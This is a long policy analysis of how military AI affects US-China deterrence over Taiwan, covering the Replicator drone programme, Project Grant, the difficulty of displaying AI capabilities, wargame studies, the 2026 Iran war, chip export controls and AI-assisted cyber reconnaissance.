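The best-documented gains so far are in paperwork. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, a Pentagon official said that an army corps had used generative AI to write operations orders for Latin America in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months. But the official was promoting the programme, and the figure does not show whether the orders were any better.

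In 2025, Indo-Pacific Command, whose region includes Taiwan, planned to use AI decision aids from a project called Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). Headquarters staff face a simulated enemy in the exercise, so it can test whether they produce plans sooner with the aids, but not whether a real enemy would find those plans harder to beat.

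Commanders also have to trust the software's output. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) reports on a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command and control. Perhaps the study's most pronounced finding was that participants tended to discount information from AI decision-support tools. Such caution is sensible with nuclear weapons, but a commander who rechecks everything loses much of the time the software saved.

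Scholars also disagree about whether AI will make the battlefield clearer. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) contrasts the hope that AI will provide better information with Edward Geist's argument that it may do more to aid deception, acting as a "fog of war machine". More confusion would weaken a case for deterrence that relies on American commanders seeing more clearly than their opponents. It might not help an invader, though, because an invader has to coordinate ships, aircraft and troops on a tight schedule.

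### Replicator

Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 as the Pentagon's attempt to supply the cheap mass. It was meant to field thousands of autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea by August 2025. The Pentagon called them "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that Hicks wanted to overcome the PLA's "advantage in mass: more ships, more missiles, more forces".

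Officials expected that spreading combat power over many machines would make US forces less dependent on a few expensive ships and aircraft, and would give an enemy more targets to find. They also expected that an enemy would have to fire interceptors that cost far more than the drones they destroyed.

The Pentagon said it planned to spend $1 billion on Replicator's first two years, a small budget for such an ambition (Robertson, 2024, *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*). The Congressional Research Service's figures add up to the same amount: a request to move $300 million from other programmes, $200 million that Congress appropriated for 2024 and a request for $500 million for 2025. Observers estimated at the time that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month. Even if Replicator had met its goal, its drones might have lasted less than a month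 at that rate.

Officials were optimistic almost until the deadline. Harvard's Belfer Center says the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office in charge, reported that the programme was on track. In June 2025 Pete Hegseth testified that it had made "enormous strides" towards fielding several thousand systems, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*.

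The armed forces had received hundreds of Replicator drones by late August, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). T. S. Allen, who had run the first phase, said that thousands more were on contract and still in production when he left that summer. The Pentagon would not discuss numbers. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact figure was classified, and that Replicator's supporters said it had succeeded in speeding up the purchase of new technology. Faster buying could matter more in the long run than one batch of drones, but it will not stop a landing until the Pentagon has used it to buy weapons.

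The drones also have to reach the fight. The systems the Pentagon has named include the Switchblade 600, a munition that circles before diving on its target, and several small surveillance aircraft. The Congressional Research Service questions whether the selected systems can cover the Pacific's long distances and cope with its weather. Short-range drones stored in Hawaii would not make an invasion of Taiwan harder unless US forces placed them on Taiwan or nearby islands beforehand, or carried them there under fire.

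Paparo insisted in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive" under a new autonomous warfare group. Most of the Pentagon's 2027 drone budget request was for that group, and Hegseth has since announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he said would have "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*). Project Agincourt, the team preparing for the command, will try to link soldiers directly with the engineers who adapt their equipment. Vincent also reported severe technical and organisational bottlenecks in the existing effort to buy and deploy drones.

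Each successor has been more ambitious than the last, and most of the promised strength is still to come. A large defence that will be ready in a few years does not make an attack look hopeless now, and it could give China's leaders a reason to invade sooner if they were already considering it. The American argument is therefore most convincing for a future force, and the years before it exists may be the most dangerous.

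### Project Grant

Project Grant is the only project on Hegseth's January 2026 list that is expressly about deterrence, and the Pentagon has told the public almost nothing about it. The Department of War memo describes it in a single line, which says it will transform deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Like the other projects on the list, it had six months to give its users a first demonstration.

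Later accounts add little to the memo's line on Grant. The Potomac Officers Club, a membership group for defence contractors, only paraphrased it, though it also reported that the Pentagon had chosen 25 companies for Agent Network, a related project on AI for managing battles. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a naval officer's long analysis of the memo, describes Grant only as "dynamic deterrence transformation".

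The memo lists Grant among its intelligence projects, which suggests that the project may use AI to track how Chinese forces respond to US military moves. A static posture might be a squadron that stays at the same base all year while officers speculate about its effect on Beijing. Under dynamic pressure, commanders might vary their patrols, exercises and announcements, use AI to track the response, and do more of whatever seems to work. This reading is only an inference from one sentence about Grant and the project's place on the list.

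If the inference is right, the hard part will be producing "interpretable results". Deterrence succeeds when a rival decides not to act, and sensors can't detect that decision. If Chinese ships return to port after an American patrol, the patrol may have deterred them, or their exercise may have ended on schedule. Beijing could also stage movements if it knew which ones the software tracked.

Another difficulty is that if a government faces pressure whatever it does, it has little reason to hold back. If the pressure made Beijing move its missiles out of their bases, the software would also have to determine whether Beijing was deterred or frightened.

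### *Weishe* and Chinese views of AI

Chinese strategists write about *weishe*, which translators usually render as "deterrence", though the Chinese word is broader. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, gives *weishe* two purposes: to dissuade an opponent from doing something, and to persuade it to do what one wants. Western theorists call the second "compellence". A Chinese naval exercise meant to warn Taiwan against declaring independence would be both *weishe* and deterrence. If the exercise were meant to push Taiwan into talks on unification, a Chinese officer could still call it *weishe*, but an American strategist would call it compellence.

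The two traditions also differ on the use of force. In the Western account that Lonergan sets out, deterrence has failed once fighting starts, whereas the Chinese textbook counts limited warning strikes as a method of *weishe*. So a claim in a Chinese text that AI will strengthen *weishe* may mean that AI will help China prevent an attack, extract concessions, or both. Project Grant's English phrase "dynamic pressure" could be similarly ambiguous.

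In his report to the Communist Party's 2022 congress, Xi Jinping called in a single sentence for a powerful system of strategic deterrence forces and faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" (quoted in Yuan 2026, *China and AI-Military Integration*). The sentence does not explain how the unmanned forces would serve deterrence.

The Chinese analysts Yuan surveys expect many of the same benefits as Paparo does. They think AI will help commanders simulate an opponent's forces, assess the battlefield more accurately and decide sooner. They also hope it will let the PLA "overtake on the curve", a phrase from motor racing for passing a leader when conditions change. Yuan judges that China has not overtaken the United States in military AI but is closing the gap quickly.

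These analysts also worry that AI could undermine deterrence. AI might let US forces find China's nuclear missiles on land and at sea and destroy them with conventional or nuclear weapons. It might also improve American missile defences against any that survived. China would then be less sure that it could retaliate. This fear is prominent in Yuan's survey partly because he concentrates on AI and nuclear weapons. Even so, the American argument about drones around Taiwan leaves out this risk.

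### The display problem

A secret capability cannot deter anyone, but revealing it may help a rival to defeat it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) sets out three options. A government can hide the capability to preserve its military value, claim to have it without showing it and risk not being believed, or demonstrate it and risk a countermeasure.

Green and Long give the example of American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States was very good at this but kept it secret, because Moscow could respond by building quieter submarines. When a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviet Union did respond, and the United States took years to recover some of the advantage it had lost. Hicks had the same concern in 2025, when she said the Pentagon must be careful about what it shows because "a long-term investment can only be revealed once".

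The table extends the invented numbers used earlier. American AI again cuts the true chance of a successful invasion from 60 to 40 per cent, and in the last row a Chinese countermeasure removes three-quarters of that effect.

| What the United States does | Success as Beijing estimates it | True chance of success | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the AI | 60% | 40% | China attacks and probably fails |
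| Claims to have it, and Beijing sees one chance in four that this is true | 55% | 40% | China attacks and probably fails |
| Demonstrates it | 40% | 40% | China holds back |
| Demonstrates it, and China finds a countermeasure | 55% | 55% | China attacks and probably succeeds |

Demonstrating a capability therefore deters a rival only until the rival learns to counter it. After that, the defender is worse off than if it had kept the capability secret. The value of a demonstration depends on how long the rival takes to counter the capability and whether the defender has a replacement ready.

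In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long found that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they can potentially duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. They argue that an impressive display can bring political gains for years in a long peacetime rivalry, which gives states more reason to reveal such secrets than earlier scholars had suggested.

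Governments can sometimes show what a weapon can do without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false information about how. By 1988 the CIA had seen no sign of a Soviet system to counter them. Holmes (2020) recommends this approach more generally in *Article Review 145*. A navy could convince a rival that it can hit ships from a given distance without disclosing how its missiles find them.

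### Why AI is harder to display than a missile

A ballistic missile usually remains dangerous after a test. A rival can track the flight and calculate the missile's range, but still has no easy way to stop it. With AI, the advantage may depend on the rival not knowing what the software looks for. *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (Wilner, Babb and Davis, 2021) describes how European authorities used AI to intercept people-smugglers in the Mediterranean, then found that the smugglers were sending out misleading mobile phone data. An armed force that suspected which signals gave away its convoys could try the same thing, and would have more money than smugglers to spend on decoys.

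Military AI is also difficult to demonstrate convincingly. Joe Burton, one of dozens of experts Wilner and colleagues consulted, said of nuclear deterrence that "we knew what a nuclear explosion looked like". Better targeting software produces nothing as unmistakable. A government can film a drone swarm hitting a set of targets, but viewers cannot tell how many rehearsals it took, whether people were steering the drones, or what would happen if the targets moved and jammed the signals. Wilner and colleagues call for research into an AI equivalent of an open weapons test that would not reveal the technology.

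Even a state that owns a military AI system may not know exactly what it can do, so the claims that a rival doubts could be wrong. Lonergan points out that engineers who build generative models struggle to explain why a model produced a particular output. Secrecy makes this worse because, as Holmes warns, troops who never practise with a hidden weapon under realistic conditions are likely to use it badly.

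Rivals can also respond to AI quickly. Quieter submarines take years to build, but an exposed software flaw may take only days or weeks to repair, so a capability that relies on the flaw might deter for only a few weeks after a demonstration. The rival may also copy the idea. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debated the risk that revealing a secret capability helps the technology spread. Hicks called the Chinese "talented fast followers".

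One advantage of AI here is that developers replace models so often that an armed force could show last year's version and keep this year's hidden. That would meet Green and Long's condition that the owner can replace what it reveals. It works only if the new version does not share the old one's weaknesses and the rival believes in improvements it has not seen.

Drones are easier to display than decision-support software because observers can count them, photograph them and watch them fly, although Paparo gives "decision superiority" the larger role in deciding a war. The Pentagon nevertheless kept many details of its Replicator drone programme secret. Hicks promised to reveal more "at a time and place and manner of our choosing", and some members of Congress complained that even they could not get enough information to judge the programme.

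Secrecy about a shortage can help deter a rival if the rival overestimates the size of the force. This may have worked for Replicator until officials began saying publicly that it had delivered hundreds of drones. But a rival that overestimates American strength may also build up its own forces to match.

Some American strategists would count that reaction as a benefit. War on the Rocks published an argument for revealing weapons selectively so that adversaries waste resources on the wrong responses, citing the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft late in the Cold War. But a government that reveals its AI to make China spend more can't convincingly say that it wants no arms race. CSET advises governments and companies to consider whether, how and through which channel to reveal a capability. For example, the same drone test could look defensive in a briefing to Chinese officers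 but threatening in a recruitment video.

### What wargames have found

No study has isolated the effect of AI on whether a state attacks. China did not invade Taiwan in the decades before the Pentagon began to adopt modern AI, and it has not invaded since. American ships and aircraft, nuclear weapons, the risk to China's economy and the difficulty of crossing the strait could each explain this without AI. Researchers have therefore turned to wargames, in which they can change one condition at a time, but few of these games have tested deterrence directly.

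In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, published the results of an early exploratory wargame in which players could use autonomous and unmanned systems and choose how much autonomy to give them. Players changed the level of autonomy to signal resolve. The researchers concluded that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones, but that replacing manned forces with machines might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. In the game, the speed of the machines led to unintended escalation.

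RAND's finding about manned systems makes sense, because a government that puts its own soldiers in danger will find it harder to stay out of a war. But it conflicts with Paparo's advice not to send a human to do what a machine can do. Drones may be better than manned systems at stopping an invasion but less likely to convince Beijing that the United States would fight. RAND's conclusion rests on a single game, which it ran before generative AI was in wide use and presented as an initial look at the subject.

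In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, another RAND team (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) studied how such weapons would perform in battle. They adapted the rules of a commercial board game and ran two experiments comparing remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles with vehicles whose AI helped crews understand their surroundings. The engagements involved companies, units of roughly a hundred soldiers. Such results can inform the first steps of the denial argument, but they cannot show whether a government would call off an attack.

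CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment. In early 2023, the Washington research centre recruited 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups advised a fictional nuclear power, Green State, as its rival, Purple State, threatened a smaller ally. The only difference was that one group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that Purple had some.

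The game had three rounds. In the first, a crisis without fighting, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple hit an airfield and a naval base with cruise missiles. In the third, it launched conventional strikes across the region, including on forces that supported Green's nuclear weapons. After each attack, the players recommended a military response and judged the risk of nuclear escalation.

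Knowing about the rival's AI made no statistically significant difference to the players' strategy in the first round, the parts of Purple's forces they wanted to attack, or the nuclear risk they saw. It did make a difference in the last round, when players who did not know what Purple's AI could do chose a significantly harsher conventional response. Some of them argued that they should "escalate to de-escalate".

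CSIS took the first results as evidence against the claim that AI creates a security dilemma, but the experiment's design doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If the 29 players split about evenly, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only very large differences between the groups, of about one standard deviation. It also compared known with unknown AI, and had no group whose rival lacked AI. CSIS says the study needs more players, more levels of AI capability and more participants from outside the United States.

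The game could not show whether AI deters an attack, because the organisers had decided in advance that Purple would escalate whatever the players did. Its most useful result is that uncertainty about a rival's AI may lead people to use more force once fighting has begun. If so, hiding a capability carries a risk that Green and Long's trade-off does not include. The finding about force comes from one comparison among several in a small sample, so another team would need to repeat it.

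*Human vs. Machine* (2024) reports a larger game, in which 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The main purpose was to compare their choices with those of language models. A direct test of the American argument would put experienced players in the attacker's position, vary only the AI they believe the defender has, and record how many choose not to attack. Such a test would be feasible, though American players would be a poor substitute for China's leaders.

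### The Iran war as a demonstration

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed other countries military AI in use, without a staged demonstration. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Yuan cites the war, including the killing of much of Iran's top leadership in the first hours, as evidence of how deeply AI has entered military operations.

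A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that US forces now use AI in combat and can process targets very quickly. The implications for Taiwan are less clear. Planners of strikes on a country like Iran can list many buildings and bases in advance, but defenders of Taiwan would have to find moving ships among decoys while the PLA jammed their sensors and attacked their networks. The campaign also showed AI supporting an attack, which may make a threat of punishment more believable but provides little evidence about whether drones could stop a landing.

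The war also exposed the system's limits. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Newsweek described press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

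If old data caused the strike, rivals have learned that a fast system can give wrong results with high confidence when a place has changed. They could exploit this by moving forces often, changing how they use buildings and planting false signals. Rivals might also be more afraid of a country that keeps using such a system after a terrible mistake. But fear of American error is a poor basis for deterrence, because a rival could be hit by accident even if it holds back.

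Outsiders cannot tell how much of the campaign's speed came from AI and how much from years of intelligence work, large stocks of weapons and weak Iranian defences. Even an AI supplier may not know. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time, but The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, did not know what part, if any, the model had played in the strike on Minab.

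## Why do Washington and Beijing read the same build-up differently?

Washington sees drones that could sink an invasion fleet as defensive because it wants to prevent an invasion of Taiwan. Chinese officials object to the same drones because they think the threat of invasion keeps Taiwan from leaving China for good. The two governments know roughly what the drones would do but disagree about whether they are defensive. They have had similar disagreements over advanced chips and AI that looks for weak points in computer networks.

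### Drones around Taiwan

Taiwan has had its own government since 1949. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. American officials see drones that could defeat an invasion as protecting the status quo without harming a peaceful China. The range of one such drone, the Switchblade 600, partly supports this view. The Pentagon bought it under Replicator, and it can fly about 40 kilometres, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. From Taiwan, it could hit landing craft near the beaches but not the ports they sailed from.

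Beijing believes that it too is practising deterrence, because it thinks the threat of force stops Taiwan's politicians from declaring independence. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if major incidents bring secession about, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification run out. If drones made an invasion hopeless, this threat would no longer be credible, so Beijing sees them as support for Taiwan's permanent separation.

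The political scientist Thomas Christensen argued in *China, the U.S.-Japan Alliance, and the Security Dilemma in East Asia* (1999) that weapons protecting Taiwan can alarm China even when they are defensive, because China relies on the threat of force to prevent political change there. Theorists usually expect defensive weapons to calm a rival. Christensen had missile defences in mind, but his argument applies equally to drones.

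The two governments also interpret their past agreements differently. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait held that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. American officials say that this acknowledged the position without accepting it. In 1979 Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for the sale of defensive arms to the island. In a 1982 communiqué, Washington said that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales and intended to reduce them gradually. American officials tie that reduction to China's peaceful conduct, but Chinese officials treat it as a promise that Washington has been breaking for more than forty years.

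Washington sees the present order as Taiwan's actual position, which nobody should change by force, while Beijing sees it as a single China whose division is temporary. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Taiwan will one day accept unification, and that half of this chance depends on military pressure. If drones make the pressure useless, the chance falls to 20 per cent. Washington would say that nothing has changed, because the same government still controls Taiwan, but Beijing would say that the United States has halved China's prospects of unification.

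The drones' short range is good evidence that nobody plans to invade the mainland, but it does little to reassure Beijing, because invasion is not what Beijing fears. Rivals that can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones may escape the security dilemma, but only if they agree on what each is entitled to defend.

The Chinese argument also has a weakness, because drones that can stop an army don't prevent Beijing from trying to persuade the Taiwanese to accept unification. If Chinese leaders expect persuasion to fail without a threat of force, their main obstacle is public opinion in Taiwan. A Chinese official might answer that this opinion depends partly on whether people in Taiwan think time is on China's side, and that American weapons encourage them to wait.

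Washington could try to ease China's fear by promising that the drones would not be used to defend Taiwan if it declared independence. But Beijing would have to trust future presidents to keep that promise. Repeating it too often might also lead Taiwan to doubt that the United States would defend it at all.

### Limits on advanced chips

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy and manufacture certain advanced chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the chips were "used in military applications" in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). In the rule, BIS (2022) wrote that China had "mobilized vast resources to support its defense modernization", and cited weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses among its concerns. Officials who see China's military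 as a danger regard withholding chips as a mild measure, because it slows that military without threatening force.

Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, answered the next day that Washington was acting "out of the need to maintain its sci-tech hegemony", according to AP's *China lashes out at latest U.S. export controls on chips* (2022). China Daily carried the view that the controls were part of a "well-calculated and systematic push to contain China's rise in technology". Xiao later described a similar Chinese belief that Washington wants to deny China its legitimate right to technological progress.

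Statements by American officials can support both readings. Three weeks before the 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. That goes further than keeping chips out of Chinese weapons. A narrower policy is difficult, though, because the same processor can train a shopping assistant or a program that picks targets, and an exporter can't tell which it will be used for.

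The United States has since both tightened and loosened its export controls. In November 2023 BIS required licences for advanced chips going to firms headquartered in China, even if the firms received them elsewhere. In May 2025 it stopped enforcing parts of a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains that, a year after BIS stopped enforcing parts of the worldwide scheme, it had to remind exporters that the 2023 requirement still applied.

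The rule of November 2026 closed a gap. Chinese companies could use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop anyone from getting round existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". (The rule's title refers to "super intelligence", which is now the US government's name for AI of every kind.)

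The law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

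"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure for chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. At typical efficiency, that many H100s would need about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly the amount used to train some of the largest models. The limit therefore covers data centres much too small to train a leading model in a useful time. An American official could reply that an army mostly needs to run models, which takes far less computing than training them, and that operators can link small centres together, which is why the rule counts linked centres as one. But such a low limit will also affect many ordinary businesses, which are what Beijing means by China's development.

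Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning the application of US law to dealings between other countries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the rule departed from an understanding between the two presidents (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

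Lawyers at Morrison Foerster, who have no reason to take Beijing's side, also describe the controls as part of a "larger geopolitical effort" to limit the computing available to Chinese companies for military and civilian purposes. The controls have a real military rationale and are also meant to keep the United States ahead. Beijing is right that they reach far beyond the PLA, but this does not show that American officials are insincere about the PLA, since they may think only broad controls can work.

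The two governments also disagree about where Chinese progress comes from. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reported that Mao credited China's "self-reliance" and did not address the allegations against particular firms. Tighter limits look like protection against theft if the companies copied American models, as Washington alleges, but like an attempt to hold back a successful competitor if they did the work themselves.

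### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, a month before the American rule, China proposed export controls of its own. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biotechnology and solar power. Officials cited national security and said that some AI systems can write and alter malicious software without human help and could threaten critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

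The Nanfengchuang magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) gives the thresholds in China's draft AI export controls. A company would need permission to transfer the core technology of a large model that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or ranks among the world's ten best. The draft would also restrict software agents that can break a task into 20 or more steps, and systems that coordinate 60 or more agents. It would ban exports of models trained on the state's core data and of high-performance agents made for defence or critical infrastructure. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites, and the controls would not cover technology a company has already released openly.

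Nanfengchuang traced the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese company whose AI agent became famous in early 2025. Manus moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore that summer and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 they ordered the parties to cancel the sale, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. The magazine summed up the new approach as putting "technological sovereignty" first.

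Beijing explained its controls much as Washington explains its own. The commerce ministry called the revision a regular part of managing trade that "does not target any specific country or region", according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Thirty-two days later, the same ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security. The American rule, meanwhile, abolished the US export classification for AI model weights, the files that contain a trained model, just as China was proposing a control on models.

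China would restrict what leaves its own companies, which most foreign users would not notice, whereas the United States restricts what a Malaysian data centre may do for a Chinese customer. Guo's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction is therefore fair. But both governments use export controls to keep a rival from benefiting, so a Chinese official who knows why Beijing blocked the Manus sale can largely understand why Washington guards its chips.

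Sometimes one government cites the other's measures as its reason for acting. On 22 June 2026, China restricted exports to ten US entities and took government procurement measures against 46 US companies. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), said it was responding to Washington's "egregious practice" of adding Chinese firms to a list of "Chinese military companies". American officials made that list because they thought the firms were helping the PLA.

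### AI reconnaissance of Chinese networks

On 27 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about tools that would automatically survey the networks of China's power grids and utilities. OODA Loop's summary of the report, *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*, says the tools would look for software flaws and would also cover other adversaries. Asia Business Daily's summary, *U.S. Department of Defense Begins Developing AI Weapons to Penetrate Chinese Networks*, adds that the Pentagon would work the results into its war plans. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, so the details remain uncertain.

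One person familiar with the Pentagon's position called the plan "a response to what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails". A Chinese television reporter read this quote to Mao Ning, China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson, and asked her to comment. She called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" and said that before AI was available, it had already been attacking China's critical infrastructure and placing tools there for later use. The ministry published the exchange as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

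American officials make the same accusation against China. In February 2024, US agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks to be ready to disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denied it. Each government therefore treats its own intrusions as a response to the other's. The Pentagon also presents its spending as a response to China. In the same week as the Financial Times report, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spends More on Surveillance of China's Subs, Satellites* (2026) described a $12.6 billion plan, including offensive cyber capabilities, that the Pentagon justified by citing an "unprecedented Chinese military buildup".

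Outsiders would have trouble judging motives even if they knew who had started the build-up. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan argued that states break into each other's networks partly for defence, to learn what attacks may be coming. A government that discovers an intruder cannot tell whether they came to spy or to prepare sabotage, because both require the same access.

Mapping China's power grids is harder to justify as defensive than mapping its military networks. An analyst seeking warning of a Chinese cyberattack would watch the units that carry out such attacks. A map of a grid is more useful for switching it off, or for threatening to. The threat could still serve a defensive purpose, as deterrence by punishment, but Chinese civilians would suffer if Washington carried it out. AI makes the mapping more alarming because software could search many networks at once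 and repeat the search whenever they change.

### How sincere officials reach opposite conclusions

Officials know their own intentions and the weaknesses of their own programmes, but have to infer their rival's intentions from what it builds. Each government therefore compares its own modest expectations with its rival's published plans. Beijing sees a request for more than $50 billion for drones, but American officials know that Congress may not pay for them. Washington sees thousands of notices for PLA AI contracts, many of which Chinese officers know are small.

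Officials also tend to see a rival as more united than it is, as Jervis observed in 1976. China Daily described the American chip controls as a well-calculated and systematic push, while lawyers at Morrison Foerster say they came "in fits and starts". When BIS issued the November rule, it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. American officials make a similar mistake if they treat every Chinese laboratory as part of one plan.

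Someone who already believes that a rival is following a plan can fit almost any event into it. A Chinese analyst can call tighter US chip controls containment, and can call permission to sell the H200 an attempt to keep China dependent on American chips. BIS gave the second interpretation some support when it wrote of "promoting the global adoption of American technology". American analysts can likewise interpret a Chinese denial as deception and a Chinese admission as a threat.

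Military planners are also expected to prepare for the worst. Suppose preparing for a hostile rival means a loss of 1, and a hostile rival would inflict a loss of 20 on an unprepared state and 5 on a prepared one. A government that sees a 10 per cent chance of hostility expects to lose 2 if it does nothing (0.1 × 20) and 1.5 if it prepares (1 + 0.1 × 5). It therefore prepares, even though it thinks its rival is probably harmless. The rival sees the preparations but can't tell from them whether the government thinks hostility is 10 per cent or 90 per cent likely.

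That calculation leaves out the rival's response. If preparing has a 20 per cent chance of turning a peaceful rival hostile, the overall chance of hostility rises from 10 to 28 per cent. The expected loss from preparing is then 2.4, so the government would do better not to prepare. If planners on both sides ignore this effect, they will prepare too often, and each side will take the other's response as proof that it was right to prepare.

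China's policy of military-civil fusion makes worst-case planning more tempting. It is meant to make civilian research, companies and infrastructure serve the armed forces as well. American officials conclude that any advanced chip sold in China could end up helping the PLA, so they restrict sales to all Chinese buyers. To a Chinese engineer at a civilian company, these restrictions look like an attack on the whole economy. Fusion has gone less far than the name suggests, since state-owned firms and institutes still lead in the PLA's AI contracts, but an American official deciding on a licence can't count on that.

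Chinese officials now describe the United States in much the same way. In her March remarks, Mao also accused Washington of asking large technology companies to serve its military and political aims. On 27 February, the US government had ordered its agencies to stop using Claude because Anthropic would not lift its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In *Anthropic and the Risks of AI Military Applications and Their Governance* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University warned that such pressure would blur the line between the commercial and military sectors and could set off a global AI arms race.

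An American could point out that Anthropic refused in public and stayed in business, which is hard to imagine of a Chinese company that defied the PLA. Beijing has less reason to care about this difference, because the US armed forces got their AI anyway. Shortly after the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### A security dilemma or a conflict of aims?

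These habits could mislead two governments that want only safety, but a government can also be right that its rival is hostile. Jervis's spiral model applies only if both sides would accept the present order, and each government has a serious argument that the other would not.

The American argument relies heavily on Taiwan. In its annual report on the Chinese armed forces, published in December 2025, the Pentagon wrote that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over the island by the end of 2027, and that it would have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. Xi Jinping has tied unification to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", which the Communist Party wants to complete by 2049. This is evidence that China wants to change Taiwan's status, and a guarantee of China's own safety would not satisfy that aim. The 2027 date is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a government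 can want the ability to win a war without having decided to start one.

The *2026 National Defense Strategy*, which the Pentagon published in January, depends less on judging Beijing's intentions. It argues mainly that any state able to dominate Asia could cut Americans off from the world's most important markets. It calls for a strong denial defence along the first island chain and disclaims any wish to dominate or humiliate China, but never names Taiwan. The danger of a dominant state in Asia would justify a build-up even against a China with modest aims, because aims can change. China therefore could not gain much American restraint by behaving well.

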